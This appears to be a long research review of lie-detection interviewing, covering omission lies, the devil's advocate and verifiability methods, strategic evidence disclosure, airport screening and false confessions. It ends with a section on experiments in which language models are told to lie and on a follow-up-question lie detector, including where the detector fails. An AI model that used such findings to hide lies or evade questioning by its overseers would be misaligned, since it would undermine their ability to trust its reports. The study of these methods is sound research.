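A model statement also does little to make suspects reveal what they are leaving out. Everyone in the 2025 surveillance experiment heard one, and the interviewer also asked them to sketch what happened in the park after the man's phone call, when the second meeting took place. None of the liars who were hiding both meetings mentioned either meeting. They knew what they had to leave out, so when asked for more detail, they said more only about the rest of the walk.

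### Lies embedded in true accounts

In an embedded lie, the true material makes the invented part harder to detect. Suppose, for example, that honest people give 60 details about an afternoon on average, and people who invent the whole afternoon give 40, with a standard deviation of 25 in each group. The difference is d = 0.8, and an ideal interviewer who went only by the number of details would judge about 66% of people correctly. If liars instead invented only a quarter of the afternoon and described the rest as fully as honest people, they would give 55 details on average. The difference would fall to d = 0.2, and the interviewer's accuracy to about 54%.

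This calculation assumes that the liar describes the true parts as fully as an honest person would, and some evidence suggests he may not. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which everyone carried out the same mission, but the liars had to lie about the reason for it. The interviewer never asked about the reason, so the liars could truthfully describe what they had done. They still gave fewer details than the truth tellers. Both groups had the same memories, so the liars must have been less willing to share them. An embedded lie may therefore be easier to detect than the calculation suggests, as long as the liar is cautious throughout his account.

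Researchers do not know how much true material weakens the signs of deception, because the main meta-analyses combine embedded lies with complete fabrications. In these analyses, truth tellers reported more of what they saw, heard or otherwise sensed (d = 0.36) and more complications (d = 0.58), and liars gave more common knowledge details (d = −0.40). Many of the figures for omission lies are similar. But Vrij, Leal and colleagues point out that nobody had compared omission lies with the other kinds in a single experiment using these measures, so differences between the experiments could be hiding differences between the lies. An earlier study by Lyn Van Swol and colleagues in 2012 did compare omission with false information and found that omitters used fewer words such as "because", but only seven of its participants had given false information.

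### Details that can be checked

The verifiability approach, another way of judging a statement without evidence, counts the details that an investigator could check. These include things the suspect did with a named person or in front of a camera, and things that left a trace, such as a phone call, a receipt or a card payment. A liar has to give enough detail to be believed, but any detail the police can check may expose him, so he tends to give details they cannot check. The interviewer can widen the difference between truth tellers and liars by asking the suspect to include details she can check, because truth tellers then add more of them than liars do.

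Two 2021 meta-analyses, one led by Nicola Palena and the other by Bruno Verschuere, pooled the research on this approach. Vrij, Leal and colleagues cite both for the finding that truth tellers are more likely than liars to offer sources an investigator can check.

The approach suits the version of the wallet case in which the man claims to have watched a film at home. If he was really in the shop, he can't produce a phone call or a delivery that places him at home. The approach suits a lie of omission much less well. A man who admits the visit but leaves out the wallet has a receipt for his pen, the shop's camera may show him reading the magazines, and every detail he offers will check out. Counting checkable details would not distinguish him from an honest customer, who could offer the same evidence and could not prove that he had taken nothing.

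The approach may help more when the omission covers a stretch of time. If the thief leaves out half an hour in the betting shop, the officer can ask what he did in that half hour and whether anything could confirm it. The thief then has to reveal where he was, invent something or offer nothing to check. An innocent man who spent the half hour walking alone would also have nothing to offer, so a lack of proof is weak evidence of guilt.

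### Finding what is missing

Outside evidence can reveal an omission only if it covers what was left out. Vrij, Leal and colleagues give the example of a man who describes his day but leaves out a lunch with someone. Camera footage can prove that the lunch took place, but not what the two discussed. An honest man would probably have no way to prove his version of the conversation either.

Without evidence, the officer has to judge whether the suspect has said less than an honest person would, but honest people also leave out a great deal. The hidden-camera recording contained 23 complications that both groups could have reported. Over two accounts, truth tellers mentioned 39% of them and liars about 27%, so most of what was missing from the liars' accounts was also missing from the honest ones.

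The researchers could tell that 27% was low only because dozens of honest people had described the same recording. An officer seldom has such a comparison, though other customers who were in the shop at the time could provide a rough one. She could also compare the man's account with another statement of his. In the 2026 experiments on model statements, participants watched two crime videos. They described one truthfully, as a baseline, and the other either truthfully or deceptively. Comparing the detail in the two statements helped to distinguish truths from lies in writing, but again not in speech.

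She could also compare how much detail the man gives in different parts of a single account. If he describes the magazines at length and the counter in one sentence, the counter is the obvious place to ask more. The evidence for this is mixed. In the 2024 experiment, liars gave much less detail than truth tellers near the gap and about as much elsewhere, but this pattern did not appear in the 2025 experiment. The man may also have said little about the counter because nothing happened there, so the officer would have to ask him about it before concluding anything.

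## Experiments on lies about opinions and plans

When someone lies about his beliefs or plans, there is no event that a camera could have filmed, as there is when he hides something he did. Investigators may know what he has told other people, but those statements can support opposite conclusions. The handbook chapter *Deception Detection* (Vrij, 2015) describes al-Balawi, an informant whom Jordanian intelligence had recruited to supply information about al-Qaeda. The CIA knew he had posted extreme anti-American views online, but decided that they were part of a good cover. In December 2009 he killed seven CIA agents and a Jordanian officer in a suicide attack.

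Lies about plans are also hard to detect because people sometimes state a plan honestly and then change their minds, so what someone later does will not always show whether he lied. An honest account of a plan also contains no remembered sights or sounds, because nothing has happened yet. Vrij reports that the amount of detail, which helps separate true from false accounts of the past, is less likely to do so for accounts of the future.

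Asking for outside confirmation may not help much either. In *Combining the Devil's Advocate Approach and Verifiability Approach to Assess Veracity* (2023), Leal, Vrij and colleagues asked people for anything that would confirm their stated opinion, such as a named person or a social media post. Honest people offered 0.92 sources on average and liars 0.84, which is no real difference. An earlier experiment found that honest people offered more than liars.

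### Arguing for and against a view

The devil's advocate method tests an opinion by comparing how well a person argues for it and against it. Suppose a man privately thinks violent protest is necessary, but when an interviewer asks for his view, he says he opposes it. She asks for all the reasons that led him to this opinion. She then asks him to play devil's advocate by imagining that he holds the opposite view and giving all the reasons he can think of for it.

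Someone who truly opposes violence should give better answers when asked for reasons supporting that view than when asked for reasons against it. People tend to look for information that confirms what they already think, so they have more practice with arguments for their own side. Those arguments also fit their other beliefs, and people often speak passionately about views that matter to them. Arguments for the other side are less familiar and should be less detailed.

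The devil's advocate request lets a liar say what he really thinks, which should help him answer it well, but he has probably prepared reasons for his false opinion. He may also try to make both answers equally good, since most liars assume that inconsistency looks suspicious. The researchers therefore expect an honest person's answers to differ clearly in quality and a liar's to be similar.

### Tests of the devil's advocate method

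Leal, Vrij and colleagues introduced the method in *Detecting true and false opinions* (2010). They interviewed 17 truth tellers and liars. Truth tellers said more and started answering sooner when they argued for their stated view than when they argued against it, and liars did the opposite. In a second experiment, 25 observers found truth tellers more plausible, personal and emotionally involved when they argued for their view than when they argued against it. Liars' two answers did not clearly differ.

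In *All mouth and trousers* (Mann, Vrij and colleagues, 2023), truth tellers' supporting answers were far more plausible than their opposing ones (d = 1.59), while for liars the difference was almost zero (d = 0.04). These effect sizes compare two answers within one group, so they can't be compared directly with effect sizes for differences between liars and truth tellers. In a test Mann and her colleagues published in 2022, the drop in quality from supporting to opposing reasons was larger for truth tellers than for liars, with a d of 0.47 for plausibility and 0.35 for clarity.

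In the 2023 experiment on opinions and checkable sources, 150 volunteers rated their agreement with 20 statements on subjects such as Covid-19 vaccination. The researchers picked a subject each volunteer felt strongly about, and told about half the volunteers to claim the opposite view. Everyone could prepare for as long as they wanted. Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol*, used a similar design with 171 new volunteers. They rated answers for passion and for eloquence, a single score that combined plausibility, clarity and how personal the answer sounded.

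The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The 2026 figures for opposing reasons come from subtracting the published differences. The last column shows how much more truth tellers' ratings fell than liars' did.

| Experiment and rating | Truth tellers, reasons for | Truth tellers, reasons against | Liars, reasons for | Liars, reasons against | Effect size d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
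| 2023, plausibility | 4.42 | 2.70 | 4.08 | 3.20 | 0.51 |
| 2023, clarity | 4.66 | 3.14 | 4.35 | 3.55 | 0.48 |
| 2026, eloquence | 4.84 | 3.45 | 4.22 | 4.03 | 0.72 |
| 2026, passion | 5.01 | 3.41 | 4.08 | 4.07 | 0.96 |

In the 2023 study, the difference came mainly from the devil's advocate answers. Liars argued more plausibly and clearly than truth tellers in these answers, presumably because the liars believed what they were saying. The two groups' supporting answers did not differ significantly in quality. In the 2026 study, truth tellers were also more eloquent when they gave supporting reasons.

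Counting words or arguments was a poor way to detect lies. In the 2023 study, liars gave more arguments for their professed view than truth tellers did, and their two answers differed more in length, contrary to the 2010 result. Leal and her colleagues suggest that liars find it easier to add quantity than quality. A false opinion also gives an investigator few leads to follow, so a liar has less reason to keep it short.

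To try to widen the gap between liars and truth tellers, the 2026 experiment also had half of the volunteers watch an actor argue for the opinion they were about to profess before they gave their reasons. Leal and her colleagues expected people who really held the opinion to build on the actor's arguments more than liars, who would have thought about them less deeply. Truth tellers were much more eloquent than liars in support of their view after watching the actor (d = 1.01), but hardly more without him (d = 0.17). The researchers count this as support for their prediction, but the overall tests of whether watching the actor changed the difference between liars and truth tellers were not significant (p = 0.124 and p = 0.069), so the benefit needs confirming.

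### How far an interviewer could rely on it

CREST's practitioners' guide *The Devil's Advocate Approach* states that the differences are large enough to notice unaided during an interview. There is little evidence for this. In the 2023 experiment, trained coders rated transcripts, and nobody had to decide who was lying. In 2026, other coders also watched the recordings, and the differences in eloquence were smaller than in the transcripts.

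The 2026 paper also overstates how useful the effects are. It equates a d of 0.50 with 69% accuracy and a d of 0.80 with 79%, but those percentages give the share of one group that scores above the other group's average. If scores follow bell curves, an interviewer would be right only about 60% of the time with the smaller effect and 66% with the larger. The differences in the table correspond to 64% accuracy for eloquence and 68% for passion.

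Comparing two answers from the same person accounts for differences in how articulate people are. But it could still misjudge an honest person who has studied both sides of a question and argues them equally well. The researchers chose topics on which people held strong views, so the results may not apply to weakly held opinions.

A liar can beat the comparison by deliberately giving a poor devil's advocate answer. Six liars in the 2026 experiment said they had pretended to be confused when asked for one. This is a good tactic because honest people are supposed to find the request difficult. Anyone who has read about the method could use it.

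### Testing a stated plan

People prepare for a plan before they carry it out, and the preparation can leave evidence. Suppose a woman at a border says she is travelling to visit her sister. She has no sister there and is delivering a package for a smuggling gang. The officer has footage of her collecting the package the day before but doesn't mention it. The officer asks how she prepared for the trip, whom she met and where she got the things in her bag. If she leaves out or denies collecting the package, her account contradicts the footage.

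Clemens, Granhag and Strömwall tested this use of SUE in an experiment published in 2011, which Clemens summarises in her doctoral thesis, *Detecting lies about past and future actions* (2013). They had 120 volunteers plan either a criminal or a harmless act and intercepted them before they carried it out. The interviewers asked the volunteers what they intended to do and how they had planned it. They disclosed the evidence early to one group and used a different version of SUE with each of the other two.

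Liars' statements about their intentions and planning fitted the evidence less well than truth tellers' did. SUE increased this difference, as it had in experiments on past crimes. The thesis summary gives no effect sizes, so it does not show how accurately an interviewer could have judged individuals.

Evidence that someone has prepared to do something also cannot show that they still intend to do it. A contradiction about the woman's preparations suggests that she is hiding something about the package, but she may have decided overnight not to deliver it.

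An officer without such evidence can ask about the planning itself. In a study Clemens reports, 120 mock suspects faced expected questions about their intentions and unexpected questions about how they had planned. Liars found the planning questions harder to answer than truth tellers did. The liars' most common strategy was to stick to their cover story, which is difficult when the story doesn't include any planning.

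Warmelink, Vrij and colleagues (2012) compared expected and unexpected questions about a forthcoming trip. By Vrij's account, liars had the chance to prepare. The interviewer began with expected questions, such as what the main purpose of the trip was. She then asked unexpected ones, such as how the person would travel and which part of the trip had been easiest to plan. She also asked the person to describe in detail their mental image of the most important thing they would do there.

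Liars gave significantly more detail than truth tellers in answer to the expected questions and significantly less in answer to the unexpected ones. An interviewer who asked only about the purpose of the trip might therefore have found the liars more convincing. This resembles the 2023 result on opinions, where liars had also prepared for the obvious question and offered more arguments for a view they did not hold.

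Interviewers ask for a mental image on the theory that people who mean to do something tend to picture themselves doing it. In an experiment by Granhag and Knieps, truth tellers were more likely than liars to say that planning had brought images to mind. Liars who claimed an image described it in less detail than truth tellers did.

Questions about places can also expose a false plan. Vrij describes an experiment in which an undercover interviewer chatted to real tourists and to people posing as tourists. When the interviewer asked them to point out on a map the places they intended to visit, the liars were less accurate.

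### Hiding one of two aims

Suppose the woman at the border really has a sister and intends both to visit her and to deliver the package, but tells the officer only about the visit. None of the experiments described here covers this case, in which a person really has two aims and reveals only the harmless one. This case also matters most for questioning an AI system that openly pursues one goal and hides another.

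The nearest test is a 2023 experiment by Mann and colleagues on opinions about protest. The 110 volunteers read about people who had suffered an injustice and reported which actions they would approve of, on a scale from displaying a poster to physical violence. Half then answered an interviewer honestly. The others had to claim that they approved only of much milder action, or of none. Many of these liars could therefore admit part of their real view.

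The devil's advocate comparison failed. Neither group's answers were noticeably less plausible, clear or personal when they argued against their stated view. Truth tellers' plausibility ratings averaged 4.39 when they supported that view and 4.45 when they argued against it, while liars' ratings averaged 3.19 and 3.15.

Mann and her colleagues blame the wording, which they had simplified because practitioners found the original question difficult to use. The interviewer asked only whether the volunteer could think of any arguments against the actions. Eighteen truth tellers and eight liars used a phrase such as "not really", and coders found these replies more plausible than the others.

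The kind of lie may also have mattered. Someone who secretly approves of breaking windows may have nothing against posters. Asking her to argue against posters doesn't invite her to say what she really thinks, so there is no reason to expect her to argue unusually well. If this is right, restoring the original wording would not by itself make the method work on people who hide the more extreme part of their view.

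Liars sounded less plausible than truth tellers throughout the interview, but this may be because their position was harder to defend, whoever argued for it. The volunteers had rated the injustices at almost 9 out of 10 for unfairness, and the liars had to argue that people should do little or nothing about them. The volunteers were also not hiding very extreme views, as only three of the 110 approved of civil disobedience or anything stronger.

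Unexpected questions have the same weakness here as they did with the man who really was in the shop. The woman has planned the visit, so she can describe a vivid image of her sister's kitchen and find the street on a map. The officer would have to ask about something connected to the delivery, such as what she will do on the afternoon her sister is at work.

Someone who hides an aim might still give less detail in general. In an experiment described by Vrij and colleagues, people who lied only about the reason for a mission did so. But that mission was already over, and the experiment did not test people who had two real reasons and could admit to one.

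SUE seems better suited to this case, as long as the officer's evidence concerns the hidden aim, as the footage of the package does. A receipt for her sister's birthday present would only confirm what she has said.

Without evidence, the officer can still ask whether she has any other reason for travelling, but cannot show that a denial is false. An interviewer asking about opinions can go further and name a view that the person might be hiding. For example, someone who has spoken only of posters may deny that she approves of breaking windows. The interviewer can then use the devil's advocate method and ask for her reasons for and against breaking windows. If the denial is false, it is the kind of lie the method was designed for, but the interviewer has to guess the hidden view first.

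## Evidence from real interviews and field trials

In Parkhouse and Ormerod's laboratory experiment, interviewers who asked unexpected questions and judged each person on the spot did not do significantly better than chance. *Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) had earlier reported far better results with a related method at European airports. That trial is unusual because the interviewers were security agents doing their normal job and the researchers still knew for certain that some passengers were lying.

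### Questioning passengers at airports

People who fly to the United States on an American airline have to pass a short security interview at or before check-in. *Aviation security by consent* (Dando and Ormerod, 2020) describes the usual version, in which an agent checks the passenger's documents, asks everyone the same questions about luggage and watches for "suspicious signs" such as sweating or agitation. Most of the questions need only a yes or no, and some frequent flyers answered before the agent had finished asking.

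Slides that Ormerod and Dando presented at a 2015 workshop include notes on how such questioning can go wrong. An agent stopped a student and asked what his father did. The student said his father had goods and moved them around. The agent suggested "import and export", and the student agreed. Because the agent had supplied the innocent explanation, he didn't learn whether the student could give one.

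Ormerod and Dando instead developed a method called Controlled Cognitive Engagement, which takes about three minutes. The agent begins with friendly conversation, which shows how the passenger talks when nobody is challenging her. He then asks open questions that commit her to an account. Finally, he asks about something she ought to know if the account is true. He goes through these stages three times before deciding whether to send her for further checks.

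Science News' *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* gives the example of a screening agent asking a passenger who claims to have studied at Oxford how to get from the train station to the university by public transport. A real graduate should know, but someone who has memorised a cover story may not. Each question depends on the passenger's earlier answers, so a liar cannot prepare for all of them. According to Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014), agents flag passengers who become evasive and uninformative when challenged.

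Unlike an interviewer using SUE, the airport agent has no evidence about the passenger. He could check her answer about the bus route from Oxford station, since the route exists whether or not her story is true, but he may not have time in a three-minute interview. He therefore relies mainly on how her answers change when he tests her.

To evaluate the method, the researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 agents at several European airports to a week of classes and a week of on-the-job training, which all but two passed. The other 83 agents continued to use the suspicious-signs method.

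Over eight months, 204 mock passengers tried to get past the agents in a trial that Ormerod and Dando describe in The Conversation's *Airport security measures aren't good enough*. Each received a valid ticket, an itinerary and a false cover story, and the airline's database contained a matching record. They had a week to research their stories, and they arrived with passports and suitcases. The researchers paid them £60, and another £60 if they got through. The agents did not know who the mock passengers were, and met only about one for every 1,000 genuine passengers.

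Agents using the new method stopped 66% of the mock passengers, compared with fewer than 5% for agents using the usual method. The University of Sussex reports that detection rose from 60% in the first month to 72% in the sixth with the new method, and fell from 6% to zero with the usual one. With only a few dozen mock passengers a month, the rise could be due to chance, but the gap between the methods is far too large to be.

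A method that stopped everyone would catch every liar, so how well the methods work also depends on how often agents stopped honest people. Pacific Standard's *To Find Suspicious Travelers, Try Talking to Them* puts this at about 3% for both methods, among genuine passengers who later agreed to take part in the study. Science News reports that agents flagged less than 1% of all genuine passengers. The researchers do not know how many of these passengers were lying.

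If 3% is the right figure, balanced accuracy was about 82% for the new method and 51% for the usual one. The usual method's result agrees with the laboratory finding that people who judge demeanour do little better than chance. The new method's accuracy is well above the 65% that Parkhouse and Ormerod's interviewers achieved with questions about space and time.

Most of that difference lies in how the interviewers judged honest people. The laboratory interviewers caught 55% of liars, not far below the airport agents' 66%, but they disbelieved 25% of truth tellers. Airport agents know that nearly every passenger is honest, which probably makes them slower to suspect anyone. They also had two weeks of training and could base questions on a passenger's answers, whereas the students in the laboratory followed a script.

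Even so, most of the people the agents flagged were honest. Suppose 100,000 genuine passengers and 100 mock ones pass through security. With the new method, agents would stop 66 of the mock passengers and 3,000 (3%) of the genuine ones, so only about 2% of those stopped would be liars. If agents stopped 0.5% of genuine passengers instead, that share would rise to about 12%. Real attackers are much rarer than the mock passengers were, so being flagged can justify a closer search but is weak evidence of guilt.

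The trial cannot show which part of the method worked. Agents using it may have done better because of the test questions, the rapport, the training or simply because they heard more. Dando and Ormerod compared recordings of 120 genuine passengers at Heathrow, half of whom had been through each kind of interview:

| Average per interview | New method | Usual method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions the agent asked | 10 | 27 |
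| Words the passenger spoke | 203 | 26 |
| Separate pieces of information the passenger gave | 18.5 | 1.0 |

The passengers also rated the new interview more enjoyable (4.5 versus 3.1 out of 5) and no less acceptable. Honest passengers therefore do not seem to have minded the extra questions, although they were not asked whether the questions were difficult.

Other researchers disagreed about whether airports should adopt the method yet. Timothy Levine, who has criticised much of the research on cognitive interviewing, told Inside Science that the results were "jaw-dropping" if taken at face value and that airports should start using the method and track how well it worked. Judee Burgoon, who studies non-verbal signs of deception, wanted more validation first. Mark Frank told Science News that mock passengers did not risk arrest, so they may have shown fewer signs of nervousness than real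 criminals would. That would make the test unfair to the usual method. The inventors also market their method through a company, according to their slides, so it is more important that an independent team repeat the test.

The main limitation for partial truths is that the mock passengers used invented backgrounds. The woman who is visiting her sister and also delivering a package would probably pass the agent's tests, because everything she says about the visit is true.

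### The same method with people who withhold

A laboratory experiment on this airport method comes closer to testing lies of omission. Dando and Ormerod (2019), in *Noncoercive Human Intelligence Gathering*, had 157 adults watch what seemed to be an accident, staged by two actors. One, playing a researcher, asked the other, playing a student, to help move a table, then pulled it before she had a proper grip, knocking a laptop to the floor. He blamed her and suggested she would have to pay. Before the interviews, the volunteers received an incentive to say nothing about the student.

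Some volunteers had the airport-style interview. Others had a modified cognitive interview, in which the interviewer asked them to tell everything in detail and then go over what they had seen, heard and felt, and when. In the airport-style interviews, 67% of volunteers revealed something about the student, compared with 36% in the cognitive interviews. Half of the interviewers' scripts also included a moral appeal, which stressed the volunteer's personal responsibility before each request for information. With the appeal, 65% of volunteers revealed something, compared with 39% without it.

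Dando and Ormerod suggest that people may first let something slip and then say more to keep their accounts consistent. This resembles the shift-of-strategy approach, except that the pressure comes from the person's own words rather than from evidence the interviewer holds. The result also fits the surveillance experiment with a model statement, in which none of the people hiding both meetings mentioned either one after a general request for more detail. Questions that test an account seem harder to evade than general requests.

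The comparison has weaknesses. Each interviewer finished all the interviews in one condition before training for the next, so practice may have favoured whichever method came later. The volunteers were also protecting a stranger, which is a weaker reason for silence than protecting oneself.

### What recorded police interviews can show

Suspects in real police interviews have much more to lose than participants in laboratory studies. Walsh and Bull (2015), in *Interviewing suspects*, studied 70 real interviews in England and Wales, where police follow the PEACE model. Interviews in which evidence was revealed gradually and fairly late were generally more skilled, and more often produced a comprehensive account, than those in which it was revealed early or very late.

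Walsh and Bull's result for early disclosure agrees with the mock-crime experiments. Hartwig's trained interviewers held back all the evidence until the end and judged 85% of suspects correctly, which seems to conflict with Walsh and Bull's result for very late disclosure. However, Hartwig measured lie detection, while Walsh and Bull measured how full the account was. The experiments on obtaining new information also suggest that late disclosure alone does little to make suspects say more.

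Walsh and Bull found that interviewers who disclosed evidence gradually obtained more comprehensive accounts, but this does not show that gradual disclosure produces more admissions. It also does not show that the timing caused the fuller accounts, because these interviewers were more skilled in general. They may have obtained more because they listened well, summarised what they heard and took topics in a sensible order.

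The strength of the evidence causes a similar problem. In *A Ronin Without a Master*, a study of how police in England and Wales use digital evidence, officers reported confronting suspects early and directly when the evidence clearly tied a person to a device. They were more cautious with ambiguous evidence, such as a phone's rough location. Suspects are also more likely to confess when the evidence against them is strong.

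An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose police interview 100 suspects with strong evidence against them and 100 with weak evidence. 60% of the strong-evidence suspects confess and 20% of the weak-evidence suspects do, regardless of when interviewers disclose the evidence. Interviewers disclose early in 80 of the strong cases and 20 of the weak ones.

| Timing | Strong cases | Weak cases | Confessions | Share confessing |
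|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early disclosure | 80 | 20 | 48 + 4 = 52 | 52% |
| Late disclosure | 20 | 80 | 12 + 16 = 28 | 28% |

In this example, early disclosure appears to almost double the confession rate even though it has no effect. Researchers can correct for the strength of evidence if they measure it, but not for factors missing from the recordings, such as what a lawyer told the suspect beforehand.

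Suspects also influence the timing of disclosure. *Confession to Make*, a study of inadvertent confessions, cites research in which most suspects who wanted to confess did so at the beginning. An interviewer has no occasion to disclose evidence late to these suspects. In a Canadian study it cites, a quarter of suspects changed their minds during the interview about whether to confess, and half of those had first wanted to confess but decided against it. So interviews may move only a few suspects towards confessing, and a careless interviewer can discourage one who was ready to talk.

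According to *Police officers’ use of evidence to elicit admissions*, investigators in the United States and Canada generally reveal evidence early, while those in England and Wales reveal it gradually or late. But these countries also differ in their laws and training, either of which could affect how many suspects confess, so comparing their confession rates does not isolate the effect of timing.

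In most recorded interviews, nobody knows for certain what the suspect did. Researchers can count confessions, but some may be false. A conviction does not prove that a confession was true, because the court may have relied on that confession. Researchers could study only cases with conclusive independent evidence, but suspects in those cases have unusually little to gain from denial.

Random assignment would remove many of these problems. It did so at the airports, where an honest passenger risked only a longer search, but police studies rarely use it. *The Role of Evidence in Suspect Interviewing* explains that a suspect's liberty may depend on the interview, so varying how officers conduct it for research might be illegal or unethical.

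Withholding evidence can also harm suspects in ways that experiments do not measure. *Strategic Disclosure of Evidence*, which compares the views of psychologists and lawyers, lists several problems: lawyers who do not know the evidence cannot advise their clients effectively, suspects may feel more pressure in custody, and relations between police and lawyers may suffer. The volunteers in the mock-crime experiments described earlier had no lawyers who needed to know the case against them.

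### When the held evidence is wrong

Researchers who stage mock crimes can make sure their evidence is correct, but police cannot. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* cites a British registry of 398 wrongful convictions between 1970 and 2016. Witness testimony proved incorrect in 39% of them, and 19% involved false or misleading forensic evidence. Because the registry covers only wrongful convictions, these figures do not show how often evidence is wrong in general, but they do show that neither kind of evidence can be assumed correct.

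Martijn van Beek, Ray Bull and Melissa Chen tested how interviewers react to such a mistake. They recruited 50 Dutch police interviewers, who averaged nearly 15 years' experience, and 50 students to play suspects. The guilty students took a head teacher's phone from an office, and the innocent ones picked it up and dropped it. Each interviewer followed a written plan to reveal several pieces of evidence gradually. One piece was a statement from a schoolmate claiming that the suspect had asked him during the morning break about selling a phone.

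That conversation had never happened, but neither the interviewers nor the trainer who wrote the plan knew this. All the students, guilty and innocent, denied the conversation, said they had once quarrelled with the schoolmate, and named other people who could confirm where they had been.

Only 11 of the 50 interviewers visibly took this in, for example by promising to check the alibi or summarising it accurately. Four favoured the schoolmate's version. The other 35 remained neutral, often noting the disagreement and moving to the next topic. The suspect's denial was true, but under SUE it would count as a statement-evidence inconsistency, and one interviewer wrote afterwards that it was very clearly a sign of lying.

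Some interviewers who stayed silent were still open to the suspect's innocence. In a questionnaire after the interviews, eight of the neutral interviewers wrote that their suspect might be innocent, and three wrote that someone should look into the schoolmate's claim. Seven of the eight were interviewing guilty suspects, so an open mind does not guarantee a correct judgment. Even if the interviewer has an open mind, an innocent suspect who sees no reaction may conclude that explaining is pointless. The alibi may also go unchecked if the interviewer doesn't record it clearly.

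The study's design may have made interviewers seem less responsive than they would be in a real case. They could ask follow-up questions, but they were told to return to the plan and cover every topic in order. The coders treated strict adherence to the plan as neutral behaviour. The study therefore shows how interviewers behave when they have a disclosure plan to finish, as officers who have just learned SUE also do.

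More experienced interviewers were less likely to respond to the new information, as were those who had taken the full national training course but no further specialist training. The researchers suspect that many of these interviewers took an earlier version of the course, which put less weight on suspects' alternative explanations, but they could not test this because they did not know when each person had trained.

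### Fabricated evidence and false confessions

An interviewer who makes up evidence creates the same danger deliberately. In the best-known experiment, published in 1996, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel had students type on a computer and warned them not to press a certain key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing it, though none had. Students were more likely to sign a confession, and to come to believe it, if another person claimed to have seen them press the key.

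The false witness changed what innocent people thought had happened. Someone who is typing fast cannot be sure which keys he hit, so he may trust the witness more than his own memory. A person with a clear memory may still confess if he thinks nobody will believe him. But pressing the wrong key is much less serious than theft, so the experiment shows how a false confession can arise but doesn't measure how often suspects make one.

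Researchers who study confessions largely agree about what raises the risk of a false one. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* describes a survey in which experts identified false evidence as a risk factor, along with threats, promises and moral excuses that imply leniency. They considered adolescents, people with compliant or suggestible personalities, and people with intellectual impairments or mental health conditions to be especially vulnerable. DNA tests have proved that some people convicted after confessing were innocent.

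In a 2014 meta-analysis, Christian Meissner and colleagues compared accusatory interviewing methods, such as the Reid technique, with information-gathering ones, such as PEACE. In laboratory experiments, information-gathering methods produced more true confessions and fewer false ones. The group's 2024 update again favoured information gathering. The field studies in the 2014 review recorded whether suspects confessed but not whether the confessions were true, so they could not show which methods produced more reliable confessions.

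Counting only confessions can mislead an officer about whether pressure works, because a higher confession rate can make each confession less informative. In an invented example, 40% of guilty suspects and 2% of innocent ones confess in an ordinary interview, so guilty suspects are 20 times as likely to confess. If pressure raises these rates to 60% and 12%, more guilty suspects confess, but they are only five times as likely to confess as innocent ones.

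### What to teach interviewers

Trainers need to prepare interviewers for suspects and evidence that differ from those in the experiments. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025), a University of Twente review for police practitioners, recommends disclosing evidence late or gradually. It warns that revealing too much early to overwhelm the suspect often leads to unreliable statements and helps liars convince interviewers. Laboratory and field research agree on these points.

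The review also advises trainers to teach interviewers to adapt how they disclose evidence instead of following a fixed protocol, because real interviews are less predictable than experiments. The Dutch study supports this advice, since most of its interviewers continued with a sound plan for gradual disclosure even after hearing a good reason to doubt one item of evidence.

Adaptive questioning is harder to teach and test than a fixed protocol. Hartwig's trainees learned a set order of questioning in about three hours, and the researchers could check whether they had followed it. The airport agents needed two weeks to learn to make up test questions from what a passenger had just told them. If every interviewer adapts differently, a study can show whether the training works, but it can't easily show which of the interviewers' decisions helped.

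Training exercises could recreate the situation the Dutch interviewers faced. A trainer could put one false statement in a practice case file and have the suspect offer an alibi that contradicts it. The trainee would have to decide whether the suspect is lying or the evidence is wrong, and ask for details that would let a colleague check the alibi.

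## Experiments questioning AI systems told to lie

Researchers can instruct an AI system to lie so that they can be sure when it is lying, much as they assign volunteers to be guilty in a mock-crime experiment. The experiments described here use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers assign a model its role in a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. They can also return the conversation to an earlier point and ask a different question, which a police officer cannot do with a suspect.

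### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) used this ability to build a lie detector. To separate lies from mistakes, they counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt.

After a suspected lie, the questioner asks a yes/no question about something else and records the answer. She then resets the conversation to just after the suspected lie and asks the next question, so that no answer influences another. The researchers wrote 48 questions. Of these, 24 were about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), 10 were about simple facts ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 had no clear answer, such as a request to choose randomly between yes and no. A statistical formula weights the answers and combines them into a probability that the original statement was a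 lie. The researchers set the weights using 1,792 statements by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. About half of the statements were lies.

The questioner does not need to know the truth about the disputed statement or get a confession. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?", it never answered yes.

The table gives the results as AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

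| Kind of lie | AUC |
|---|---:|
| GPT-3.5 lies on instruction about unfamiliar topics | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 lies on instruction about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5 lies because its role gives it a motive | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 agrees with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |
| Two other models lie on instruction | 0.80 and 0.88 |
| Five versions of a small LLaMA model lie after training to do so | 0.46 to 1.00 |

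Pacchiardi and colleagues called the detector "surprisingly general", but it did worse in the more realistic cases. To test lies with a motive, they wrote 52 scenarios that didn't instruct the model to lie. In one, the model played a witness who had recognised the burglars, feared them and told the police he had seen nothing. They kept generating new answers until the model told an unambiguous lie, so this test excluded evasions and partial truths.

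A model that lies about a single topic resembles a suspect with one thing to hide, but the detector's AUC of 0.98 for these lies depended almost entirely on questions about lying. When the researchers used only the yes/no answers to questions with no clear answer, the AUC fell to 0.55. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect a more competent liar to answer the questions about lying less suspiciously. The detector improved when they used the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", but an outside questioner often cannot see these.

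The detector may also respond more to a model's readiness to lie than to a lie it has already told. Its score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It could raise a false alarm when a model had been told to lie but had not yet done so, and it could miss a lie if the model was told to be truthful afterwards.

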